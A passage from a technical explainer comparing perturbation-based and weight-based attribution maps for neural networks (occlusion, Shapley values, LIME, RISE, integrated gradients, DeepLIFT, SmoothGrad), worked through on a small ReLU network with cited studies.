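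The network's accuracy on the altered recordings stayed above 99.5% of its original level for every subject. The noise therefore probably didn't make the network behave erratically, although a correct label doesn't prove that a recording looks natural.

### Covering and replacing patches

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and mapped the score of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the label changed to "tennis ball".

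A third map records how a group of hidden units responded as the square moved. In a picture of a car, the most active group responded to the text painted on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. Strong activity in a hidden unit therefore doesn't establish that the decision depends on that unit.

Grey is only one possible filling. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues later used patches of random pixel values. Zintgraf and colleagues went further and treated the patch as unknown. To estimate the probability of class c without input i, they average over the values that the input could have had:

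p(c | x without i) = Σ_v p(x_i = v | the other inputs) · p(c | x with x_i = v)

The first factor is the probability of the value v given the rest of the picture, and the second is the network's output with that value in place. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who introduced the method in 2008, replaced the first factor with the overall frequency of v. For an image, this means pasting in patches from the same position in other pictures, much as shuffling does. Zintgraf and colleagues instead draw each patch from a statistical model conditioned on the surrounding pixels, so a patch in the middle of a blue sky is usually replaced with more blue sky. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are.

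Zintgraf and colleagues express the result as a difference in log odds:

score = log2( p / (1 − p) ) − log2( q / (1 − q) )

where p is the probability for the intact picture and q the probability with the patch unknown. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the score is 2. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 scores about 1, because the odds halve, whereas a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 scores only 0.06. Log odds thus keep small changes visible when the network is almost certain. A negative score means that the class becomes more likely without the patch.

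The full procedure moves a 10 × 10 patch across the image one pixel at a time. At each position it draws 10 replacements for the patch, using a surrounding 14 × 14 patch as context, and averages the network's outputs. Each pixel's final score is the average score of the patches that contain it. Pixels that are easy to predict from their surroundings score low, since the replacements look much like the original. In a picture of a saxophone, replacements taken from other images had made such pixels look important, and replacements conditioned on the surroundings concentrated the scores more on the object. The conditional score therefore depends on both how much the network relies on a patch and how hard the patch is to guess from its neighbours.

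### Removing inputs in combination

All the image methods so far remove one input or patch at a time. The small network shows why that can be insufficient. With a baseline of zero, its eight possible combinations of inputs give the following outputs:

| Inputs kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 |
| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x3 with either x1 or x2 | 1.5 |
| all three | 1.5 |

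Removing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the output at 1.5, so each scores 0. Removing x3 lowers the output to 1, so x3 scores 0.5. The scores add up to only a third of the output because x1 and x2 have the same effect together as either has alone. Removing both lowers the output to 0.5, a change of 1.

Shapley values divide this change among the inputs. Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. To calculate them, one removes the inputs one at a time, records how far the output falls at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the falls for each input. In the small network, removing x1 doesn't change the output if x2 is still present, but lowers it by 1 if x2 has already been removed. In three of the six possible orders, x2 is removed before x1, so the Shapley value of x1 is (3 · 0 + 3 · 1) / 6 = 0.5. By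 symmetry, x2 also gets 0.5. Removing x3 lowers the output by 0.5 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.5 too.

The usual formula groups together the orders that have the same inputs still present:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are kept, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. For x1, the possible sets are the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding x1 to them raises the output by 1, 0, 1 and 0. The sum is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as before.

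The three values add up to 1.5, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six earlier explanation methods together under the name SHAP and proved that, within a class of additive scores, only one solution has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) names these as local accuracy (the scores add up to the output), missingness (an absent input gets a score of zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score can't fall).

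However, the uniqueness proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), so different baselines still give different Shapley values. The proof determines how to divide the credit only after a baseline is chosen, and that choice is the most disputed.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the systematic list of combinations by random ones. They darken random parts of the picture, run the network and give each pixel the average score of the runs in which it was visible. With N masks M_1 to M_N, the score of pixel u is

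S(u) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k(u)

where f is the probability of the class and E[M] is the average value of a mask.

Switching each pixel on or off independently would allow a huge number of possible masks, and tiny scattered changes can affect a network's output in ways that have little to do with the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a 7 × 7 grid and switch each cell on with probability one half. They enlarge the grid smoothly until it is slightly larger than the picture, then crop it at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The smoothing also creates values between off and on, which dim a pixel without hiding it.

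In the small network, the average output is 1.25 when any one of x1, x2 or x3 is present, so each input scores 1.25. An input with no effect on the output would score 1, the average over all eight combinations of present and absent inputs. Only the amount above 1 is therefore informative, and here it is 0.25 for all three inputs.

For a photograph, the average comes from a small sample of the possible masks, so the map is somewhat noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which the background stays speckled, partly because of this noise. As with any random sample, halving the noise takes about four times as many runs.

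The baseline also depends on whether the mask is applied before or after preprocessing. Multiplying by a mask sets hidden pixels to zero, which means black in the original image. But networks usually receive preprocessed images, and if preprocessing subtracts the average colour, for example, zero means that colour instead. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking the preprocessed image amounts to choosing a constant baseline image, even if unintentionally.

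### A simple model fitted to the runs

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also runs the network on random combinations. Instead of averaging the outputs, it fits a linear model to them and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
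2. Grey out a random selection of superpixels and run the network, and repeat this many times.
3. Give each altered picture z a weight of exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original picture x. Pictures that differ a lot from the original therefore count for less.
4. Select at most K superpixels, for example 10, and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares.

For text, words are perturbed instead of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. In one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", so the classifier had learned from the message headers.

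The width σ of the weighting determines what LIME measures. For the small network, if all eight combinations count equally, a linear model with a constant term has coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which match the Shapley values. If σ is so small that almost only the intact input and the single removals count, the coefficients approach 0, 0 and 0.5, which are the single-removal results. Changing σ can therefore move the coefficients from one set of values to the other, even with the same network, input and baseline.

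The linear model can be fitted to either probabilities or logits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that logits suit a linear model better because logits and the model's outputs can both take any value, but the coefficients then describe changes in the logit, which are further removed from the final decision. If the model is fitted to probabilities, its coefficients describe changes in probability, which is the unit people care about, but it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

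LIME also can't describe anything that its pieces don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Greying out superpixels would not reveal this rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with the same kind of linear fit as LIME, but replaces LIME's distance weights with weights that favour combinations in which nearly all or nearly none of the inputs are present. The fitted model must also match the network's output exactly when all inputs are present and when all are absent. If the fit includes every combination, the model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

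### Searching for a single mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for one mask that deletes as little of the picture as possible while lowering the class score as much as possible. With m(u) = 1 for a pixel that stays and 0 for one that goes, they minimise

λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(picture altered by m)

The first term adds a penalty of λ for every deleted pixel, and f is the probability of the class. Deleting a pixel can mean replacing it with a constant colour, adding noise or, as in most of the paper's experiments, blurring. The paper also describes the reverse search, which keeps as little of the image as possible while preserving the score.

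The two searches can mark different inputs. Deletion finds everything that could support the decision, while preservation finds a smallest set that suffices. In the small network, suppose the baseline is zero, masks keep or remove whole inputs, and the penalty is 0.1 for each input deleted or, in the preservation search, kept. Deleting all three inputs gives the best total, with an output of 0 and a penalty of 0.3. The best way to preserve the score is to keep x3 and only one of x1 and x2, because keeping both would increase the penalty without raising the output.

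Fong and Vedaldi find their masks by gradient descent, usually in 300 steps, so their perturbation method needs access to the inside of the network. The starting point affects the result. If the search for a deletion mask began at the intact input (1, 1, 0.5), it would remove x3 and then stop, because the gradients of x1 and x2 are zero there. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already deletes a circle in the centre, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop from blurring the whole picture.

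A search this flexible can also exploit quirks of the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalise differences between neighbouring cells and randomly shift the picture by a few pixels during the search.

Anyone can check the result by blurring the marked area and seeing how the score changes. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon instead of the jar, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. For a picture of a truck, a competing method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

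The penalty weight λ has no natural value, and changing it changes the size of the mask. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes λ by fixing the mask's area in advance and searching for the mask of that area that gives the highest network output. Repeating the search for several areas shows how small the mask can be before the output drops below a chosen level.

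### How many runs it takes

Removing n inputs one at a time takes n runs in addition to the original one, while calculating exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs, that is 20 runs compared with about a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, consider the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations the main challenge for attribution methods.

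The table gives the scores for the small network and the number of runs for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Occlusion, random masks and LIME use the settings from Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison of the three.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Runs for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 441 (a 64 × 64 square in steps of 8 pixels) |
| Random masks | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
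| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 560 trillion (a 7 × 7 grid) |

Conditional sampling also takes a lot of computation. A 10 × 10 patch fits into such a photograph in 46,225 positions, so taking 10 samples at each position requires 462,250 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Computers have become faster since, but the number of runs is still high. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 random masks per image.

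Recent work tries to focus on testing promising masks. One common approach, greedy search, divides the picture into regions, tests each one, keeps the best and then tests which of the rest adds most to it. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs. Greedy search can miss inputs that only matter together. In the small network, a greedy search for the two inputs that matter most removes x3 first, because removing x1 or x2 alone changes nothing. Removing either x1 or x2 next leaves the total change at 0.5, although removing x1 and x2 together would have changed the output by 1.

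*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with TRACE, a method that searches directly for the best set of exactly k regions. TRACE draws a batch of random sets of that size, runs the network on each, keeps the highest-scoring sets and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next batch. With R rounds of M sets each, the search takes at most R · M runs, however many regions the picture has. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of them. Gu and colleagues say that the result is the best set TRACE tried, which may not be the best possible.

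TRACE was tested on two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases in which the models gave wrong answers. Altering the picture with a single TRACE mask reportedly corrected 94.44% of the cases for one model and 96.00% for the other. If a user needs a full ranking, a greedy search can start from the set that TRACE finds, but this requires further runs.

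## When do the two kinds of map agree, and why do they part?

In a linear model, the two kinds of map agree exactly. Let the output be

f(x) = b + w_1 · x_1 + … + w_n · x_n

and replace input i with its baseline value x′_i. All the other terms stay the same, so the output falls by

w_i · x_i − w_i · x′_i = w_i · (x_i − x′_i)

In a linear model, the occlusion score is the fall in the output when an input is replaced. It equals a weight-based score, the weight times the change in the input. Replacing several inputs at once lowers the output by the sum of their separate scores, so the order of removal makes no difference and the Shapley values equal these scores.

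### Curvature and interactions

In a nonlinear model, the gradient changes from place to place, and a Taylor expansion shows what this does to the scores. Write d_i for x_i − x′_i and g_i for the gradient of input i at x. Write H_ij for the rate at which g_i changes as input j changes. H_ii then measures how the output curves along input i, and H_ij measures how inputs i and j interact. Moving only input i to its baseline lowers the output by

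removal of i = g_i · d_i − ½ · H_ii · d_i² + …

The first term is the gradient times the change, and the rest is the gap between the two maps. Because d_i is squared, doubling the change quadruples the gap, as long as the curvature stays the same. Interactions appear once two inputs move together:

removal of i and j = removal of i + removal of j − H_ij · d_i · d_j + …

For example, take f = x1² + x1 · x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 2 and the gradient is 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so gradient times input gives 3 and 1. Removing x1 lowers the output by 2, and removing x2 lowers it by 1. The maps differ for x1 because f is nonlinear in x1, and agree for x2 because f is linear in x2. At (2, 2), gradient times input gives x1 a score of 12 and removal gives it 8, so the gap grows from 1 to 4. Removing both inputs at (1, 1) lowers the output by 2 rather than 3, the sum of the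 two single removals, because each single removal already takes away the whole product x1 · x2.

A ReLU network is linear between the points where a unit switches on or off, so gradient times change equals the change in output up to the nearest switching point. In the small network at (1, 1, 0.5), lowering x3 to zero switches no unit, and both maps give x3 a score of 0.5. With a baseline of −0.5, however, x3 crosses zero, where a unit switches. Gradient times change is then 1 · 1 = 1, but the removal score is 0 because the output is 1.5 at both values of x3.

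How much the gradient at one point tells us about larger changes depends on how quickly the model's gradient can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for two classes of function. If the model can be a polynomial of any degree, its gradient at one point rules out no labels at other points, because some polynomial always fits both the gradient and the labels. If the model's gradients must be smooth and bounded, the gradient at one point does give information about other points. The Taylor argument gives a sense of how much, since the gap for one input is at most ½ · β · d_i² when the curvature never exceeds β.

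### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to follow the gradient over the whole change instead of reading it at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients for this purpose in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change:

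score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α · (x − x′)) dα

This fits the definition of a weight-based map only loosely, because the network has to run on the inputs in between, but the scores still come from backward passes through the weights.

In the small network, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0.5) consists of the points (α, α, 0.5α). The sum inside h1 is 1 − 2α, so h1 is active for the first half of the line and inactive for the second. The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Since x1 changes by 1, its score is 0.5. The same calculation gives x2 a score of 0.5. The gradient with respect to x3 is 1 along the whole line, but x3 changes by only 0.5, so it also scores 0.5.

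The three scores add up to 1.5, the full difference between the output and its baseline value. This property, called completeness, always holds. As α grows, the output changes at a rate of Σ_i g_i · (x_i − x′_i). Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the scores. (Software averages a finite number of gradients, so in practice the total is slightly off.)

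In the example with f = x1² + x1 · x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and 0.5, while occlusion gives them 2 and 1. The scores differ because occlusion includes the whole interaction term x1 · x2, worth 1, in each input's score, while integrated gradients gives each input half of it.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from the paper by Shrikumar and colleagues that supplied part of the small network, also covers a finite change but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input and notes the sum and output of every unit both times. Under its "rescale" rule, the backward pass replaces the slope of each unit with a ratio:

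ratio = (output − baseline output) / (sum − baseline sum)

Between the baseline and (1, 1, 0.5), the sum inside h1 goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. The product along the path from x1 through h1 is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5, and since x1 changes by 1, its score is 0.5. The same calculation gives x2 a score of 0.5. The ratios for h2 and h3 are 1 and 0, which gives x3 a score of 1 · 0.5 = 0.5.

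These scores match integrated gradients because, with one hidden layer and a linear output, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average slope equals DeepLIFT's ratio. In a deeper network, the sums in later layers change at varying rates, and the average of a product of slopes usually differs from the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT still approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, but failed in an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together. Such multiplications can also make DeepLIFT lose completeness.

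DeepLIFT also depends on how a network is built. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates this with the function

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

at (3, 1), with a baseline of zero. DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Rewriting the function as ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1) − ReLU(x2)) leaves every output unchanged, but DeepLIFT now gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 both times. Perturbation maps can't differ between the two versions either, because they use only the outputs. Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know how the output responds to the inputs needs the same answer for both versions, but someone studying the internal calculation might reasonably accept different ones.

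### Which weight-based maps are the same map

Ancona and colleagues show that several weight-based methods compute the same kind of sum over paths but differ in the number they use for each unit's slope. The table gives these sums for x1 in the small network, along with the result of the connection weights method, which counts every path in full.

| Method | Number used for each hidden unit | Value for h1 | Score of x1 |
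|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights times input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | slope at the actual input | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | output divided by sum | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | change in output divided by change in sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Relevance propagation matches DeepLIFT if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin. The small network does not meet the second condition, since h1 has a bias of 1. The table's scores of 0 and 0.5 show that the rescale rule is not always equivalent to gradient times input, although Nielsen and colleagues describe the two as equivalent without any such conditions.

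Sigmoid units show why the third condition matters. A sigmoid unit has an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so it outputs about 0.5 when its summed input is near zero. If the sum is 0.01, the output divided by the sum is about 50, but the slope is only 0.25. In tests with sigmoid units, relevance propagation concentrated its scores on a few inputs and failed to produce meaningful maps.

In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also agrees with gradient times input, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Scaling the input down scales every sum by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off between the input and the baseline, and the gradient stays constant. Occlusion can still differ. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (2, 1), and all four methods give x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0,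 so its occlusion score is 1. Agreement among the four weight-based maps is therefore not independent confirmation of any of them.

With a baseline of zero, an input's occlusion score equals its value times the average gradient as that input alone rises from zero. Integrated gradients averages the same gradient while all inputs rise together. For x1 in the small network, occlusion holds x2 at 1, so h1 is inactive the whole way and the average is 0. Integrated gradients moves x1 and x2 together, which keeps h1 active for half the way and gives the 0.5.

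### Scores for one input and for many

If a model's inputs interact, no single set of scores can predict the effect of every removal. In the small network, the scores for x1 and x2 would both have to be 0 to predict the effect of removing either one alone, but they would have to add up to 1 to predict the effect of removing both.

Ancona and colleagues based a test on this limit. A map satisfies "Sensitivity-n" if, for every set of n inputs, the scores add up to the change in output from removing them all together. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and completeness is the case where n is the total number of inputs. For each n, the researchers drew 100 random sets of inputs, calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change, and averaged it over a thousand cases per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour images, photographs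 and film reviews.

Occlusion was best for small sets but got steadily worse as the set size n grew, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better for larger sets. When the researchers removed pixels from an image of a zero in the order each map ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, integrated gradients was ahead because it had marked the empty middle of the zero, where single pixels had little effect but many together had more. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed, with correlations close to 1 for almost every n, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently of the others.

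The paper also claims that its methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. The proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has two inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The function f = x1² + x2² is nonlinear but has no such pair. At (1, 1), occlusion and integrated gradients both give each input 1 and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, while gradient times input gives each input 2. Occlusion and integrated gradients agree whenever the inputs don't interact.

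### Noise instead of removal

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which steadies the map when the gradient fluctuates over short distances. It also lets units that are inactive at the original input influence the map. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every input, h1 in the small network switches on in about 8% of the copies, so x1 and x2 score 0.08 each. The gradient of x3 flips to −1 whenever the noise pushes x3 below zero, which lowers its average to 0.68. With a standard deviation of 1, the scores are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.38. All these scores are average rates of change, so they don't measure how much each input contributes to the output.

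Continuous LIME, the variant that Agarwal and colleagues proved equivalent to SmoothGrad, adds the same Gaussian noise and fits its linear model by ordinary least squares. If the noise in each input is independent with variance σ², both methods converge to

score of input i = cov(noisy x_i, output) / σ²

For the linear fit, this is the usual formula for a regression slope. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it equals the variance times the function's average slope. In their EEG study, Schirrmeister and colleagues also correlated added noise with changes in the output. If their noise was Gaussian, each class's correlations were proportional to the average gradients, although the researchers did not calculate any gradients.

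The proof covers continuous inputs, identical Gaussian noise for both methods, no distance weighting and no limit on the number of inputs with nonzero scores. Ordinary LIME switches superpixels on and off, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The equality also holds only in expectation. Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks with 2, 15 and 11 inputs, and the maps nearly coincided with about 100 noisy copies. But the number of copies their proof requires grows with the number of inputs, logarithmically for SmoothGrad and faster than linearly for continuous LIME. A least-squares fit needs at least one run per coefficient, which is more than 150,000 runs for a 224 × 224 colour image.

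### Each map fits a different neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this result to eight methods. They show that each fits a linear model to the network over a set of altered inputs, which they call a neighbourhood. The fit minimises the squared difference between either the two models' outputs or their gradients.

| Altered inputs (baseline zero) | Fit to outputs | Fit to gradients |
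|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added | continuous LIME | SmoothGrad |
| Vanishingly small noise added | none | gradient |
| All inputs scaled by one random factor from 0 to 1 | none | integrated gradients |
| All inputs scaled by a factor just below 1 | none | gradient times input |
| Inputs switched on or off | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | none |

DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation don't fit this scheme.

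Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country's health, economy and population, and explained 100 of its predictions. The maps fell into two groups according to whether they measured contributions or rates, as in the investment example, rather than whether they were weight-based or perturbation-based. Integrated gradients and gradient times input resembled LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion in measuring contributions. SmoothGrad resembled the plain gradient, which measures rates.

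Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. In the small network, a line with slope 1 fits the effect of x3 perfectly for positive values, but at x3 = −0.5 it predicts an output of 0.5 instead of 1.5. The neighbourhood with the large error may not contain any input that anyone cares about. If the model being explained is itself linear, the smallest worst-case error is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

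Still, the experiment produced the pattern the theorem suggests. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each map ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. The contribution maps did best when those inputs were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added to them.

For continuous data, they recommend methods such as SmoothGrad because they hold that an explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. That criterion favours rates from the outset. An investor who wants to know where the 115,000 dollars came from needs the contributions, which would fail it.

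### What complete scores cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a map can satisfy completeness and still be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, where "linear" means that the map of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their maps. The paper's examples are integrated gradients and SHAP, one from each family. The result applies when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. The tasks include describing the model's behaviour near an input and identifying spurious features (inputs that the model should not rely on).

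Suppose a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness then forces the input's score to be 1, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the actual input. In the small network, integrated gradients likewise gives x1 and x3 equal scores of 0.5, although slightly decreasing x1 has no effect and slightly decreasing x3 lowers the output.

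The theorem concerns how little a user can infer from the scores of methods that meet the requirements of completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. It doesn't show that these methods fail on every trained network, and it doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or single-input occlusion, which are not complete in general. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

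Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task first. Simply running the model repeatedly can then outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher x1 would change the output, one can raise x1 slightly and run the network again. This perturbation answers one specific question instead of producing a general-purpose map.

### How far maps disagree in practice

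Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, they compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. That figure alone doesn't show whether pairs from different families disagree more than pairs from the same family. A low correlation also doesn't have to mean that either map is wrong, as the investment example showed.

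In *AI-Guided Inference of Morphodynamic Attractor-like States in Glioblastoma*, Volovăț, Panaite and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case, a Dice overlap of about 0.095 between a perturbation map of brain scans and maps from Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The Dice score is twice the volume that two marked regions share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers take the low overlap as confirmation that their map contains distinct information.

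Their network was an autoencoder, which compresses a scan into 128 numbers and reconstructs the scan from them, so it has no class score. To make the perturbation map, the researchers added small blurred spots of brightness at 300 random places in one of each patient's four MRI images and measured how much the 128 numbers changed. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients each need a single output to explain, and the researchers don't state in the main text which one they used. If it was something other than the change in the 128 numbers, the maps described different quantities, and there was no reason to expect them to match.

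The strength of the spots is also uncertain, because the methods section gives a value between 0.9 and 5.4 for images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, while the table of settings gives 0.1 to 0.2. At the higher values, a spot could be several times brighter than anything in the scan. The perturbation map was at least reproducible, as two runs with the same spot positions had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

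A Dice score also depends on how much of the scan each map marks. Two unrelated maps that each mark 9.5% of the voxels at random would have a Dice score of about 0.095 on average. The main text doesn't give the threshold used to turn each map's scores into marked regions. The low overlap could therefore come from different outputs, the choice of threshold or a real difference between the methods, and the published Dice score isn't enough to tell which.

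## What do weight-based maps miss?

Most of the known failures of weight-based maps come from one way of combining the weights, so a weight-based map that combines them differently can avoid these failures. But one failure affects every map that explains a single class score, including perturbation-based maps.

### Weights without activations

Connection weights give x3 a score of 0 in the small network, although any nonzero value of x3 raises the output. When x3 is very high, only the hidden units with a positive weight from x3 respond to it, and the output has a slope of 1. When x3 is very low, only the units with a negative weight respond, and the slope is −1. Every path from an input passes through one of these two kinds of unit, so in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an input's connection weight is the sum of the slopes at the two extremes. It is zero whenever those slopes are equal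 and opposite. Water temperature could get a score of 0 in a model of a fish that thrives at moderate temperatures and disappears when the water is colder or warmer.

Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation only if they are taken before the paths are added. *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* (Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula under Garson's name that adds the paths first and then takes the absolute value. For the small network, this formula gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so x3 ranks last instead of first.

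The extremes may also lie outside the data. Suppose the small network had a fourth hidden unit, h4 = ReLU(x3 − 5), with an output weight of 100. If x3 never exceeds 1 in the data, h4 is never active and all predictions stay the same, but the connection weight of x3 rises from 0 to 100.

Weights depend on the units of measurement, so analysts usually divide each variable by its spread before training. Each weight is then the change in output for a typical variation in its variable. Niño-Adan and colleagues object that weight-based scores don't account for this division, and they propose also dividing each variable's weight by its spread. The hidden units in their experiments had no nonlinear function, so the networks were linear and the correction just converts each weight back to a rate per original unit.

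The units then matter again. Niño-Adan and colleagues remove powers of ten from each variable, but this only partly solves the problem. Ages up to 80 years with a spread of 10 become values up to 0.80 with a spread of 0.10. In months, the same ages become values up to 0.96 with a spread of 0.12, which makes the corrected weight a sixth smaller. The uncorrected weight is better for measuring how much of the output's variation comes from age.

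A static weight map is useful when the network's gradients stay close to its connection weights throughout the data, because it is then accurate and takes almost no computation. But checking whether this condition holds requires calculating the gradients.

### One function, many sets of weights

For any positive number c, ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged. A score that changes under this rescaling depends on something that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

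With c = 0.1, the first hidden unit becomes h1 = ReLU(0.1 − 0.1 · x1 − 0.1 · x2), and its output weight goes from −1 to −10. The table shows the scores for x1, x2 and x3 before and after the change.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm, cancelling form | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Garson's algorithm, modified form | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |
| Connection weights | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
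| Gradient at (1, 1, 0.5) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The factor c drops out of Garson's shares, but the modified form multiplies those shares by the outgoing weight, which still contains 1/c. The connection weights method multiplies each incoming weight by the outgoing weight, so c and 1/c cancel.

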